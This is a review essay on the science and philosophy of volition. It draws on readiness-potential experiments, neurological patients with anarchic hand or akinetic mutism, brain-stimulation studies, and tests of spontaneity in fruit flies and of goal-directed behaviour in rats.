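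The model shows how a readiness potential could arise without an early decision, but not that it does arise this way in the brain, as Haggard (2019) pointed out in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) studied people who were waiting for a target on a screen and could press a key to skip the wait. In the last 1.5 seconds before these presses, the recordings became more alike from trial to trial, and did so more than before instructed presses. Some of this increase in similarity is inevitable when recordings are lined up at the movement. But to fit the rest, the researchers had to add a reduction in noise to the model, so some process may be steadying brain activity before people act.

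Even if chance set the timing, the students could still have been acting voluntarily. Frith and Haggard suggest that people who want to act spontaneously may somehow use the fluctuations, since they find it hard to behave randomly on purpose. Someone who has agreed to move at no particular time has good reason to let the fluctuations determine when, much as a person who cannot choose between two restaurants may toss a coin.

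### Choices with something at stake

If noise determines the timing only when nothing else does, the readiness potential should shrink when people have a reason to choose one option over another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 people, who saw the names of two non-profit organisations at a time. In some blocks, they pressed a key to choose which one they would like to give $1,000 to. In others, each organisation would get $500 whichever key they pressed. In both cases, they had to respond as soon as they had decided.

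People evidently thought about the choices that counted. These took 2.33 seconds on average, and 91% matched the ratings people had given the organisations beforehand. Arbitrary presses took 0.99 seconds and matched the ratings 52% of the time, close to chance.

The usual readiness potential appeared before arbitrary presses, but the signal before deliberate choices did not differ significantly from zero. The first test for its absence was inconclusive, but when Maoz and colleagues used a baseline closer to the movement, they found moderate evidence that there was no readiness potential before deliberate choices. Fourteen of the 18 people had a significant slope before arbitrary presses, and five had one before deliberate choices. The paper's summary calls the potential "strikingly absent", which is a little strong. People made deliberate choices more slowly, but this does not seem to explain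 the difference, which remained when the researchers compared the people who deliberated fastest with those who were slowest at arbitrary presses.

The result fits the accumulator model, since a preference for one charity would drive the activity to the threshold with little contribution from noise. It also weakens the case for extending Libet's result from finger movements to decisions in general. It does not show that consciousness starts deliberate choices, because some other unconscious process could start them without producing a readiness potential.

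Having a reason to act does not always remove the readiness potential, either. The people who skipped the wait in Khalighinejad's experiment did so to save time, and Haggard reports that a clear readiness potential preceded their presses. Saving time gave them a reason to skip, but not to press at any exact moment, so noise may still have determined when they pressed.

### A cluster of features

In his 2019 review, Haggard describes volition as a capacity for action that comes from within, particularly action directed at a goal, and he thinks some other animals share it. He lists six features of volition: it leads to movement, has no external trigger, responds to reasons, aims at an outcome, is spontaneous or innovative, and involves consciousness. He does not think any one of these is necessary, but several together may be enough.

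Haggard distinguishes having no external trigger from having an internal cause. When a sudden pain in the abdomen makes a man double up, the cause is inside him, but the movement is not volitional. Voting in an election seems volitional, yet it depends on many things outside the voter, including the candidates' records and even the order of names on the ballot paper. On Haggard's account, the voter's act draws on so much information, over such a long time, that no single trigger stands out. The absence of a single trigger is a better criterion than an internal cause, because Kant's turnspit also has an internal cause.

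Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, use a shorter list, which they credit to a 2017 paper by Itzhak Fried, Haggard and two others. Four features jointly contribute to making an action volitional:

- The agent is conscious of the action.
- The action is innovative or spontaneous.
- It has no immediate external trigger.
- It is goal-directed or responsive to reasons.

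Libet's hand movements mostly have the first three and lack the fourth.

A cluster definition allows researchers to study a borderline case without first deciding whether it is volition. But the features on the list need weights, and the list doesn't give any. A committee member who votes with her party, as she always does, acts consciously and for a reason. But the chair's call immediately triggers her vote, which is neither innovative nor spontaneous. Her vote has two of the four features, while a student's bending a finger for no reason has three. If we only count features, the finger movement is more volitional than the vote.

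The features may also depend on different parts of the brain. Filevich, Vanneste and colleagues (2013), in *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice*, scanned 23 people as they picked numbers. In one comparison, a row of Xs meant people could pick any number, and a row of 1s meant they had to pick 1. In another, people saw a row of numbers, picked one more to make the row look random, and rated how free the choice had felt. The brain area linked to feeling free was not one of those usually linked to choosing without instructions. An experimenter who removes the external cue therefore cannot assume that the person will feel freer.

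### Thinking of the next word

In the talk *Beyond Volition*, Haggard (2023) argued that volition matters most when many actions are possible, whereas most experiments offer very few. He proposed studying how people generate new actions, how they overcome their own biases in competitive games, and how they solve problems to bring about something that is not yet the case. In the games, people became less predictable without seeming to need an explicit strategy. This counts against the old assumption, which Clarke shared, that choosing well requires conscious reasoning.

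To study how people generate new actions, Huang and her co-authors asked fast typists to type as many words as they could in one minute from a category, such as animals. Each person did this for 24 categories. Between words, a tone sometimes interrupted them, and the screen asked whether they had been about to type their next word. If they said yes, they had to name the word. The task was meant to have all four features of the cluster. The typists knew what they were about to do, found the words themselves without a cue for each one, and had a goal.

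Since the tone interrupted the word, the researchers used the person's usual pauses to estimate when typing would have begun. The closer the tone came to that moment, the more often people said yes. In the first experiment, with 23 people, "yes" became as likely as "no" about 1.08 seconds before the estimated start of typing. In the second, with 28 people, this happened about 1.30 seconds before. These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.40 to 1.77 seconds, and a correction for bias in the method moved both estimates to between 1.79 and 1.88 seconds.

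All of these times are much earlier than Libet's 0.2 seconds. Huang and colleagues suggest that a question can make people notice an intention sooner than they would unprompted. They also suggest that moving may distort memory, so that people who report afterwards place the intention too close to the movement. The task may also explain part of the difference. A typist who has just thought of "newt" can truthfully say she was about to type it, even if she has not begun to prepare the hand movement, and the researchers admit that they cannot separate finding a word from preparing to type it.

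In the second experiment, they also analysed brain recordings from 26 of the typists. A signal resembling the readiness potential came before the tones, and it was stronger when people said they had been about to type. There was weaker evidence that activity had already shifted towards the side of the brain opposite the hand that would type the first letter. Because the typists reported their intentions before typing the word, these results make it hard to argue that people only invent their intentions after acting.

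The signal before the tones was larger than the one before uninterrupted words, although it should have been smaller if the tones had interrupted the same process partway through. The researchers suspect that the tones fell more often in long pauses, which tend to come with a larger signal.

Typing a suitable word serves a goal, so the readiness potential before typed words also limits what we can conclude from Maoz's experiment. The two results are still compatible, because the donors responded to a new pair of names each time, while the typists had no cue for each word.

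### The power to refrain

In *The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (2015), the neurologist Nachev and the philosopher Hacker argue that researchers have paid too much attention to what happens in the brain before an act. Their most important criterion for a voluntary act is two-way control, the power to do it or refrain. People normally tell a vote from an involuntary kick without looking at anyone's brain. If the same brain signal preceded both, Nachev and Hacker would still count the vote as voluntary and conclude that the signal was not specific to voluntary acts. They attribute the readiness potential to the brain's general tendency to anticipate possible actions, in this case possible times to act.

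A test of whether a man has two-way control over his drinking must check whether he can refrain, as well as whether he can drink when asked. Nachev and Hacker suggest handing an alcoholic a glass of wine and counting how often he manages not to drink it within a fixed time. The test has to recreate the conditions that prompt him to drink, and these may be hard to find. For example, he may be able to resist the wine unless he has met some other reminder of drink earlier in the day.

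Another imagined case is the "contingent automaton", an addict who always takes a drug under certain conditions that nobody has identified, and otherwise may or may not take it. He looks like someone who sometimes gives in to temptation, but under those conditions he has no more control over taking the drug than over a knee jerk.

From the number of glasses the alcoholic refuses, we can learn what he can do in similar situations, but not what he could do in exactly the same state. Two-way control therefore does not depend on whether determinism is true.

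Haggard's review leaves refraining aside. He accepts that many people regard it as a key marker of self-control, but says that behavioural science starts from what a person did and cannot easily deal with what they could have done instead. He adds that research on inhibition has methodological problems. These are good reasons to cover refraining in a separate review, but they don't justify leaving it out of a definition. The woman who holds back her sneeze at the concert has selected what to do, even though an experimenter would have no movement to record.

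Libet himself argued that people could still refrain from moving, because the 150 to 200 milliseconds between the wish and the movement left time for a conscious "veto". His students had reported dropping some urges before they moved. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) asked whether decisions to hold back are also preceded by related brain activity. In some trials, a signal let people choose whether to press a key quickly or hold back for a moment. In 13 people, brain activity before this signal predicted decisions to hold back.

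That counts against the idea that a veto is free of earlier causes in the brain, but not against two-way control. A decision to hold back can have causes and still depend on what the person stands to lose by pressing the key.

However, counting refused glasses does not rule out a device that presses a key at random, since it would also press the key on some occasions and not on others. Nachev and Hacker have a further criterion that would exclude such a device. They treat a person's own account of what he meant to do as good, though not infallible, evidence that he acted voluntarily. This criterion does not help with animals or with patients who cannot speak.

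## Patients who act without willing or cannot start to act

When the committee member raises her arm to vote, she starts the movement herself, could ignore the chair's call if she had a reason to, and knows that she is the one raising her arm. These features nearly always occur together in healthy people, but brain damage can remove one and leave the others largely intact. Neurological patients can therefore help to show what volition consists of.

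### The hand that shut the door

Anarchic hand is a rare condition in which one arm makes movements that have a goal but that the patient does not will. *Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* describes a girl of fifteen who injured her head in a road accident, which damaged the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. She seemed to recover well, but shortly after her left arm came out of plaster, she had trouble getting that hand to let go of a telephone. A week later she picked up a ham in a supermarket and had to buy it because the hand would not release it. When she tried to open a door with her right hand, her left hand would shut it.

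The girl's left hand has to reach the door and push it the right way, and it would presumably have pushed harder against a heavier door. The feedback condition that some causal theorists use to exclude Davidson's climber would therefore not exclude the hand's movement. The movement even seems to have a goal, but the girl wanted the door open, and that did not stop the hand. The movement lacks ownership, the relation that makes an action the system's own rather than something that happens in it. A definition of volition therefore has to require that a movement respond to the goals of the whole agent, not just to a goal pursued by one circuit in the brain.

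Such patients generally know that the hand is part of their body, according to *The Role of White Matter Disconnection* (2021), but they disown what it does. "Alien hand" is sometimes another name for their condition and sometimes a separate diagnosis for a limb that feels foreign.

Willed and unwilled movements are not easy to tell apart by brain activity. *Alien Hand Syndrome* (Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky, 2010) describes a patient with a degenerative brain disease whose left hand moved sometimes on purpose and sometimes against the patient's will. Scans showed similar activity in both cases, including in the motor cortex, but only the unwanted movements activated the right inferior frontal gyrus. With only one patient, it is hard to know whether that activity helped to start the movements or was part of an effort to stop them.

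### The teacher among his doctors

The French neurologist François Lhermitte described utilisation behaviour in 1983. He put an everyday object, such as a glass, within reach of a patient's hand. Healthy people tend to ask what they are supposed to do with it, but his patients simply used it. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews the published cases, including that of a former teacher with damage to the front of both frontal lobes. When his doctors took him to a lecture room with a board and pens, he soon began to treat the doctors as his pupils.

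The teacher's behaviour lacks independence from triggers. His actions are skilled and suit the room, but the room triggered them. Unlike the girl, he does not disown them, since patients with utilisation behaviour typically say that they wanted to act as they did. Nachev and Hacker count a person's own account as good evidence that an act was voluntary, but it is poor evidence here, because a patient who would have used whatever lay on the table could say each time that he had wanted to. A better test is to change the objects without changing the teacher's aims, or to give him a reason not to touch the pens.

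Even Lhermitte's standard test is open to doubt, because a patient who is handed a glass may reasonably think the doctor wants him to use it. Tim Shallice and his colleagues therefore placed objects to one side while the patient was busy with another task. Jérémy Besnard's group later tried both methods on 60 neurological patients, along with a third in which objects suddenly appeared while the patient was describing everyday activities. No patient showed utilisation behaviour under Shallice's method. Of the 30 patients with frontal damage, three showed it under Lhermitte's method and 12 under the third. A definition of volition that requires independence from triggers must therefore specify which triggers and in what circumstances.

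Shallice explained the condition with a model he had developed with Donald Norman. Familiar routines, such as cutting with scissors, compete to control behaviour, and each suppresses the others. When the situation is new or the strongest routine does not suit it, a supervisory system strengthens one routine or weakens another. If damage disables this system, seeing scissors can be enough to make a patient start cutting. Healthy people also pick up a glass and drink without thinking, but they stop if someone tells them the glass belongs to a neighbour.

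### Awake and starting nothing

In akinetic mutism, a patient appears awake but hardly moves or speaks. *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 48-year-old woman who had strokes in the arteries that supply the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. Her eyes moved normally, but she did not respond to spoken or visual commands. She also had a thyroid storm, a dangerous excess of thyroid hormone, which makes it harder to attribute her whole condition to the strokes.

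Patients with akinetic mutism lack initiation, but they are not paralysed. They usually have normal muscle tone and reflexes, and according to *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury*, they may swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, can look much the same to a visitor but may be trying hard to move. Anyone who judged volition only by the amount of movement would therefore confuse the two conditions.

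Initiation and independence from triggers also seem to be related, since a silent patient may still answer the telephone. The neurologist Gary Goldberg proposed that one brain system, near the midline, guides actions that come from within, and that another, further out to the side, guides responses to the surroundings. Damage to the midline system would leave the other to guide behaviour, which could explain both the silent patient and the teacher who cannot ignore a whiteboard. Anarchic hand may be related too. One stroke patient with utilisation behaviour had damage on both sides of the brain to the supplementary motor area, a midline region involved in preparing movements. The researchers who described the case suggested thinking of it as a "double anarchic hand".

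### Two maps of free will

Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of free will*, looked for what the damage in such patients has in common. They collected 28 published cases of akinetic mutism or abulia (a milder loss of initiative) and 50 of alien limb, in which patients denied responsibility for a limb's movements. The damage was scattered, and only 21% of the patients with akinetic mutism or abulia had it in the anterior cingulate cortex, a midline region that researchers often link to motivation. Others in that group had damage in places as far apart as the thalamus and the brainstem.

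The researchers traced each patient's lesion onto a standard brain atlas. They then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that of the damaged spot, and looked for regions linked in this way to most of the lesions. All 28 lesions in the first group were connected to the anterior cingulate. In the alien limb group, 45 of the 50 were connected to the precuneus, a region further back. Lesions that caused ordinary one-sided weakness were less connected to the anterior cingulate, and lesions that caused hemichorea (involuntary jerks on one side of the body) were less connected to the precuneus.

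Darby and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on old case reports, without a standard examination of the patients, and inferred the connections from data on other people's brains. They could not tell whether a patient with akinetic mutism lacked the motivation to move, could not select a movement, or could not start it. They also acknowledge that the opposite interpretation of alien limb is possible. Patients with hemichorea feel responsible for movements they did not will, so perhaps their sense of agency is faulty and the patient who disowns the alien limb is right.

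Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) made a more serious criticism in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They showed that the method amounts to adding up rows from a fixed table of how strongly each region's activity correlates with every other region's in healthy people. Each patient's lesion picks out one row, or an average of several. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the total resembles the sum of all the rows, so the regions that correlate most with the rest of the brain score highly whatever the patients' symptoms are.

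Researchers reanalysed lesions that disrupted agency, apparently Darby's, and still got similar maps after moving the lesions to random places. The typical correlation with the original was between about 0.75 and 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Darby's group had argued in advance that their comparison conditions guarded against such a bias, and that their spot in the precuneus is not especially well connected. The two syndromes also gave different peaks, which supports their case. But van den Heuvel and colleagues found that clustered lesions produce a map of whatever network they lie in, and 36% of the alien limb patients had damage in the parietal lobes, which include the precuneus. The maps are therefore weak evidence that initiation and ownership have separate networks. The criticism does not affect the case for treating initiation and ownership as separate abilities, which rests on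 the patients' behaviour.

Despite its title, the study is about the initiation and ownership of actions. It uses "volition" more narrowly than usual, for the desire or motivation to act, and "agency" for the sense of responsibility for an action, and treats the two together as the perception of free will. Its findings don't bear on whether anyone could have acted otherwise or deserves blame. Michael Fox, a co-author, said in *Free Thinking* (2018), a news release from BIDMC, the hospital where he worked, that nobody knew whether the same network matters for moral decisions.

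The neurologists Drubach, Rabinstein and Molano (2011), in *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, likewise present abulia as an impairment of free will. They call volition "a metaphysical entity" that nobody can measure by physical means. But they also report relatives' complaints that a patient "just sits around the house", and an observer could measure this by counting how often he gets up without being asked.

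### Urges from an electrode

Before operating on the brain, surgeons sometimes stimulate it while the patient is awake to find areas they must not damage. *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (Fried, Katz and colleagues, 1991) reports the results of such stimulation through implanted electrodes in 13 people with epilepsy. Most of the responses were movements, but at 15 sites in four patients the current produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen.

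A current at one site made a patient feel a "need to do something with right hand", and a slightly stronger current there made the arm push away. At a neighbouring site, the patient felt an urge to move the right leg inward, but the stronger current turned the right shoulder. The urge was therefore not always a faint version of the movement that followed.

Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated seven patients' brains during surgery. Stimulating the right parietal lobe made patients want to move the opposite hand, arm or foot, while stimulating the left made them want to move their lips or talk. Discover magazine reports that a 76-year-old man, asked whether he had moved, replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved although their muscles were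 inactive. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

Patients described these wishes in words such as "desire" and "wanting to". National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* contrasts them with the "irrepressible" urges in Fried's study, but "irrepressible" seems too strong, since Fried's patients often reported an urge without moving.

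Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013), in *The Will to Persevere Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated part of the cingulate cortex in two patients. During stimulation, both expected a challenge and felt determined to overcome it. One compared the feeling to driving into a storm, according to Time magazine. Neither sham stimulation nor a current five millimetres away had this effect, according to HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* But the study had only two patients, and in *Switch-Off response to mid-cingulate cortex stimulation* (2025), a current in the same general region made a patient less alert and interfered with movement.

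These experiments show that a current at one place in the brain can make someone want to move, and that people can have this feeling without moving or move without having it. They do not show that ordinary wishes to move begin at the same place. *Free will debates* points out that the parietal lobe may make people aware of an intention that formed elsewhere, and that nobody tested whether patients could tell an artificial intention from one of their own.

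Having the urge to move is no more an exercise of volition than having the urge to sneeze. The surgeon could test for volition by giving the patient a reason to keep still and seeing whether that made any difference.

### Owning the movement and owning the motive

Desmurget's results make more sense if the brain predicts what each movement will feel like and compares the prediction with what happens. People would then feel that a movement is their own when the two match. Desmurget suggested that the stronger parietal current set off the prediction without any movement, so patients thought they had moved. The premotor current may have moved them without any prediction, so they didn't notice the movement.

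Recent work suggests that researchers can detect this kind of ownership without relying entirely on what people say. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) compared movements that a participant intended with unintended movements produced by electrically stimulating the muscles. Cells in the motor cortex gradually became more active before intended movements, but their activity rose only briefly before unintended ones, which the researchers attribute largely to how they smoothed the data. When the participant intended to move but no movement followed, activity still peaked about a third of a second before the movement would have begun.

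Harry Frankfurt described a different kind of ownership in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), using the example of an addict who hates his addiction. The man wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this last want a second-order volition, a narrower use of "volition" than the usual one. When the craving moves him instead, the addict can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug.

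The addict still controls his movements. His hand goes where he sends it, he knows that he is reaching for the drug, and he may wait until a policeman has passed. Like Locke's drunkard, he has volition in the ordinary sense. The girl with the anarchic hand does not experience the movement as her own. Addicts and people with such hands may take precautions that look similar. An addict may lock his money away, and *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (2025) lists a woman of 73 who sat on her right hand to keep it from acting. But the addict is guarding against something he will want to do, while she was guarding against movements her hand made without her wanting them.

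Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own will any more than the craving does. Even if this objection can be answered, endorsement would be too strict a condition for volition. Frankfurt thought that animals and small children have no second-order volitions, but a toddler who reaches for one toy rather than another still selects and starts the movement.

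Another of Frankfurt's examples is a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He approves of it even when there is no drug in sight. If the teacher in the lecture room said that he had wanted to teach, he might seem to endorse his behaviour in the same way, but his approval might depend on seeing the board. His doctors could check by asking him in the corridor, before he sees the board, what he plans to do next.

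## Flies that turn unprompted and rats that weigh outcomes

Animals cannot report their plans, so researchers look for volition in their behaviour. Some look for spontaneity, meaning actions that nothing in the surroundings triggers. Others look for sensitivity to outcomes by testing whether an animal stops doing something when it no longer wants the result. Each approach amounts to an operational definition of volition, which specifies what to measure.

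### A fruit fly in a white drum

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to small copper hooks and hung each one inside a drum less than six centimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but not go anywhere, and a meter recorded how hard it tried to turn left or right. For 13 flies, the drum was plain white, so turning changed nothing they could see. Two other groups of 13 could rotate the drum by trying to turn, with one group seeing a single black stripe and the other seeing even dashes.

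The flies in the white drum kept making sudden turns throughout the half-hour flight. Something inside the fly must have caused these turns, but it could have been noise, like the random fluctuations that may have determined when Libet's students moved their hands. Maye and colleagues examined whether noise could have produced the intervals between turns.

In the simplest kind of noise, a turn is equally likely at every moment. The flies' intervals did not fit this, partly because too many of them were long. But a simulation in which the likelihood of a turn drifted at random produced a similar excess of long intervals. The researchers therefore shuffled the intervals from each fly and from the simulation, which kept the same mixture of lengths but destroyed any pattern in their order. Shuffling made no detectable difference to the simulation's score on a measure of structure, but it did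 change the flies' scores. The length of a fly's interval therefore depended partly on earlier ones, which this kind of noise does not explain.

They also rejected a model in which several sources of noise drive one another in a cascade, because it produced weaker correlations between distant intervals than the flies did. They then fitted models to part of each recording and used them to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, forecast better than linear ones. The advantage was slight for the intervals and clearer for the turning force.

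Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a process that follows rules but is so unstable that tiny differences in its state soon lead to different turns. They had ruled out several kinds of noise, but that does not identify the process. They tried simulating it with three linked generators, but the simulation showed the nonlinear pattern only at settings where it no longer moved like a fly.

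They also wrote that the initiator "falsifies the notion of behavioral determinism", although they described the initiator itself as largely deterministic. They mean that nobody can predict exactly what the fly will do next, even in constant surroundings. This is compatible with determinism as philosophers define it, because an unstable process can still follow strict laws.

### Why it pays to be unpredictable

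Brembs (2010), one of the experimenters, later proposed in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* that evolution favours this kind of variability because predators and competitors exploit predictable animals. Some fish escape a sudden change in water pressure by bending into a C shape and darting away. The tentacled snake startles them with a rear part of its body, so that they dart into its mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch this way because it runs from a puff of air at an angle that varies too much for a predator to anticipate. Variability also helps animals explore, since one that always returns to the same food may never find a better supply.

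Brembs calls this trait "free will" and thinks it comes in degrees. He avoids "volition" because the word suggests willpower, and he keeps "free will" partly because of the cheating experiment that later failed to replicate. But he is describing how animals select and start their own actions, so we can use his proposal to define volition as behaviour that varies under the brain's control.

He has some evidence that animals control how much their behaviour varies. Most animals vary it more in unfamiliar situations, and experimenters can train them to vary it less. A tethered fly normally turns left and right about equally often, but if a beam heats it whenever it starts to turn left, it learns to stop turning left. The fly has no cue beforehand that its turning controls the heat, so it can only find out by turning unprompted. This is a good reason to include spontaneity in a definition, because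 an animal that only responded to triggers would have few chances to discover what its actions can do.

### What noise lacks

Unpredictability alone does not make behaviour volitional, since a radio between stations also hisses unpredictably. Brembs agrees that randomness is not enough, and points out that nobody would blame a person for harm done by convulsions during an epileptic seizure. He favours a two-stage model, which he traces back to William James. One process in the brain generates possible actions, partly at random, and another selects among them according to the animal's motives. The white drum experiment provides evidence only about the first process, because a fly that sees no change whichever way it turns has little reason to select one turn over another.

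Replacing the noise with a deterministic process doesn't help either. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that explored by a deterministic rule. Their behaviour varied, and an observer could not tell where the variation came from, so they would meet a criterion of spontaneity whether or not they had any goals.

Requiring the brain to control the variability excludes the radio but not spinal reflexes. The knee jerk is a stretch reflex, and Brembs cites work by Jonathan Wolpaw's group, which trained animals and people to make their stretch reflexes larger or smaller than usual. Brembs says this training works because the motor cortex adds variation to the reflex. Training may therefore change the patient's kick, but his kick at the next tap still does not depend on how much he values its result.

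Noise also doesn't make a movement the animal's own. The physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt put hoverflies inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder rotated, the flies turned with it, but when they turned by themselves, they ignored the same movement of the stripes across their eyes. The experimenters then glued the flies' heads upside down, which reversed the direction in which the stripes seemed to move. As soon as these flies started walking, they ran in circles. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that a fly expects its own turning to shift the scene in a particular direction, and responds when the scene moves differently. A hoverfly therefore distinguishes movement it causes from movement that happens to it, and researchers can show this from its behavior alone. However, a fly could make this distinction without having any purpose in turning.

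The fly that learned to avoid the heat comes closer to acting for a goal. It may stop turning left because it expects the heat and dislikes it. But the heat may instead have weakened its tendency to turn left, without the fly expecting anything. Bain described a similar process, in which relief from pain strengthens a movement. Experiments on rats can distinguish between these explanations.

### Spoiling the food

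A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it. Or past rewards may have linked seeing the lever to pressing it, so that the rat presses without any thought of food. The rat behaves the same way in both cases as long as the food stays attractive. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the food less attractive, a method called outcome devaluation.

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) was the first report of this effect. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and gave the control rats an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson,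 2005), the first group ate the sucrose pellets they had been earning and were then injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets. All the rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats.

No pellets arrived during this final test, so a rat could not learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. It had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that the pellets are now nasty. If rewards had only linked the lever to pressing, disliking the pellets should have made no difference. Illness alone cannot explain the result either, since both groups had been ill. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

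In an outcome devaluation test, the food that a rat earns by pressing a lever loses its value. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if it then falls, and a habit if it continues regardless. Some philosophers added a feedback condition to Davidson's theory. That condition needed a testable account of what it means for a movement to respond to a goal, and outcome devaluation provides one.

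However, a rat that keeps pressing a lever is not always acting from habit. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats fell ill once after earning sucrose. They kept pressing the lever unless they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Apparently they had to taste it to learn that they no longer liked it. Similarly, someone who orders oysters without knowing that they now disgust him is not acting from habit.

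Robert Rescorla found that devaluation could work without this extra taste. To explain the difference, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to earn sucrose by pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. Half had the injection immediately after earning sucrose, and half had it six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose. When tested without sucrose, the rats injected immediately cut back on the second action but not the first. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again also reduced the first action.

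The researchers suggest that a simpler process, in which signals associated with food directly encourage or discourage an action, influences what the animal does just before eating. If the animal then performs that action less, this is weaker evidence that it is acting for a goal. Actions further from the food are a better test, provided the animal has had a chance to learn that it no longer likes the food.

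### Breaking the link between pressing and food

Experimenters can also keep the food as desirable as before but change how much pressing affects whether it arrives. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) lists this method, along with devaluation, as a way to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Suppose that a press has a 5% chance of producing food within a second, and that food never arrives in a second without a press. Pressing then raises the chance of food by 5 percentage points. If the experimenter adds free food in 5% of the seconds without a press, food still follows presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes it more likely.

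If food starts to come without a press, a rat that presses a lever because it expects food it would not otherwise get should press less. Habitual pressing should last longer, because the lever is still there and food still sometimes follows a press. But free food might also reduce pressing by making the rat less hungry or keeping it busy at the food tray. To allow for this, an experimenter can train two actions with different foods and then give only one of the foods for free. A general loss of appetite should reduce both actions, but a rat that knows what each action does should cut back mainly on the one that used to earn the free food.

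Devaluation tests are also more convincing when the animal has two actions available. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that earned different rewards. After eating their fill of one reward, they pressed that reward's lever less than the other one. Even rats that had repeatedly received cocaine did this, so past exposure did not stop them from taking account of outcomes in these conditions.

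Devaluing a result changes the animal's attitude to it, and breaking the link between action and result changes the animal's belief about how to get it. This attitude and belief correspond to the two parts of a reason in Davidson's theory. If a rat's behaviour changes in the right way under both methods, it has states that play much of the same role in producing action as beliefs and desires. That is enough for a functional definition, although Davidson would not credit a rat with beliefs.

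### Habits

With enough practice, a rat may stop taking account of what the food is worth. Adams found in 1982 that spoiling the food no longer reduced lever pressing in rats given much more training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that spoiling the food reduced pressing after 16 training sessions but not after 31. Spoiling it also made no difference after only two or eight sessions, when the rats could hardly have formed a habit. The highly trained rats clearly preferred their usual lever to an unfamiliar one, whereas the beginners seem to have been less selective. An animal can therefore fail to respond to devaluation because it has not yet learned exactly what its action does.

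The basic result also holds in mice. In a more recent experiment, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of drinking the flavour they had been earning than after drinking a different one.

It is harder to say whether a habit is volitional. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* treats habits and goal-directed actions as two kinds of voluntary behaviour. This fits the committee member who always votes with her party and raises her arm before thinking about the proposal, because we would not class her vote as a reflex like a knee jerk. But if the sight of a lever is enough to make a rat press it, the rat resembles the former teacher who could not ignore a whiteboard.

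One way to decide whether a habit is volitional is to check whether the animal stops when the consequences become plain. Once they received the sucrose they had come to dislike, Balleine's rats soon cut back on both actions, including the one they had kept up in the unrewarded test. These rats had not had long enough to form a habit, but the same check would work on rats that had. A habit that an animal can correct in this way is more plausibly volitional than a reflex.

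### Looking down both paths

Outcome devaluation can show that a rat takes one result into account, but not that it compares several. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, claimed that animals do not compare consequences at all. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, offer some evidence against this claim. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can work out a rat's position from which cells are active.

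Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded such cells in rats choosing a path at a T-shaped junction. When a rat paused there, the position they calculated from the cells moved away from the rat's actual position, down one path and then the other. These sweeps mostly ran ahead of the rat, so it was not simply recalling how it had got there.

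Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that cells in the rat hippocampus alternated steadily between representing two upcoming paths, at a rhythm of eight cycles a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, this switching grew stronger as rats approached the decision point, but did not appear to control directly which path they took. The alternation resembles Hobbes's deliberation, in that the rat seems to consider each path in turn before it chooses. But the cells represent places, and comparing the paths also requires the rat to evaluate what it would find there and choose accordingly.

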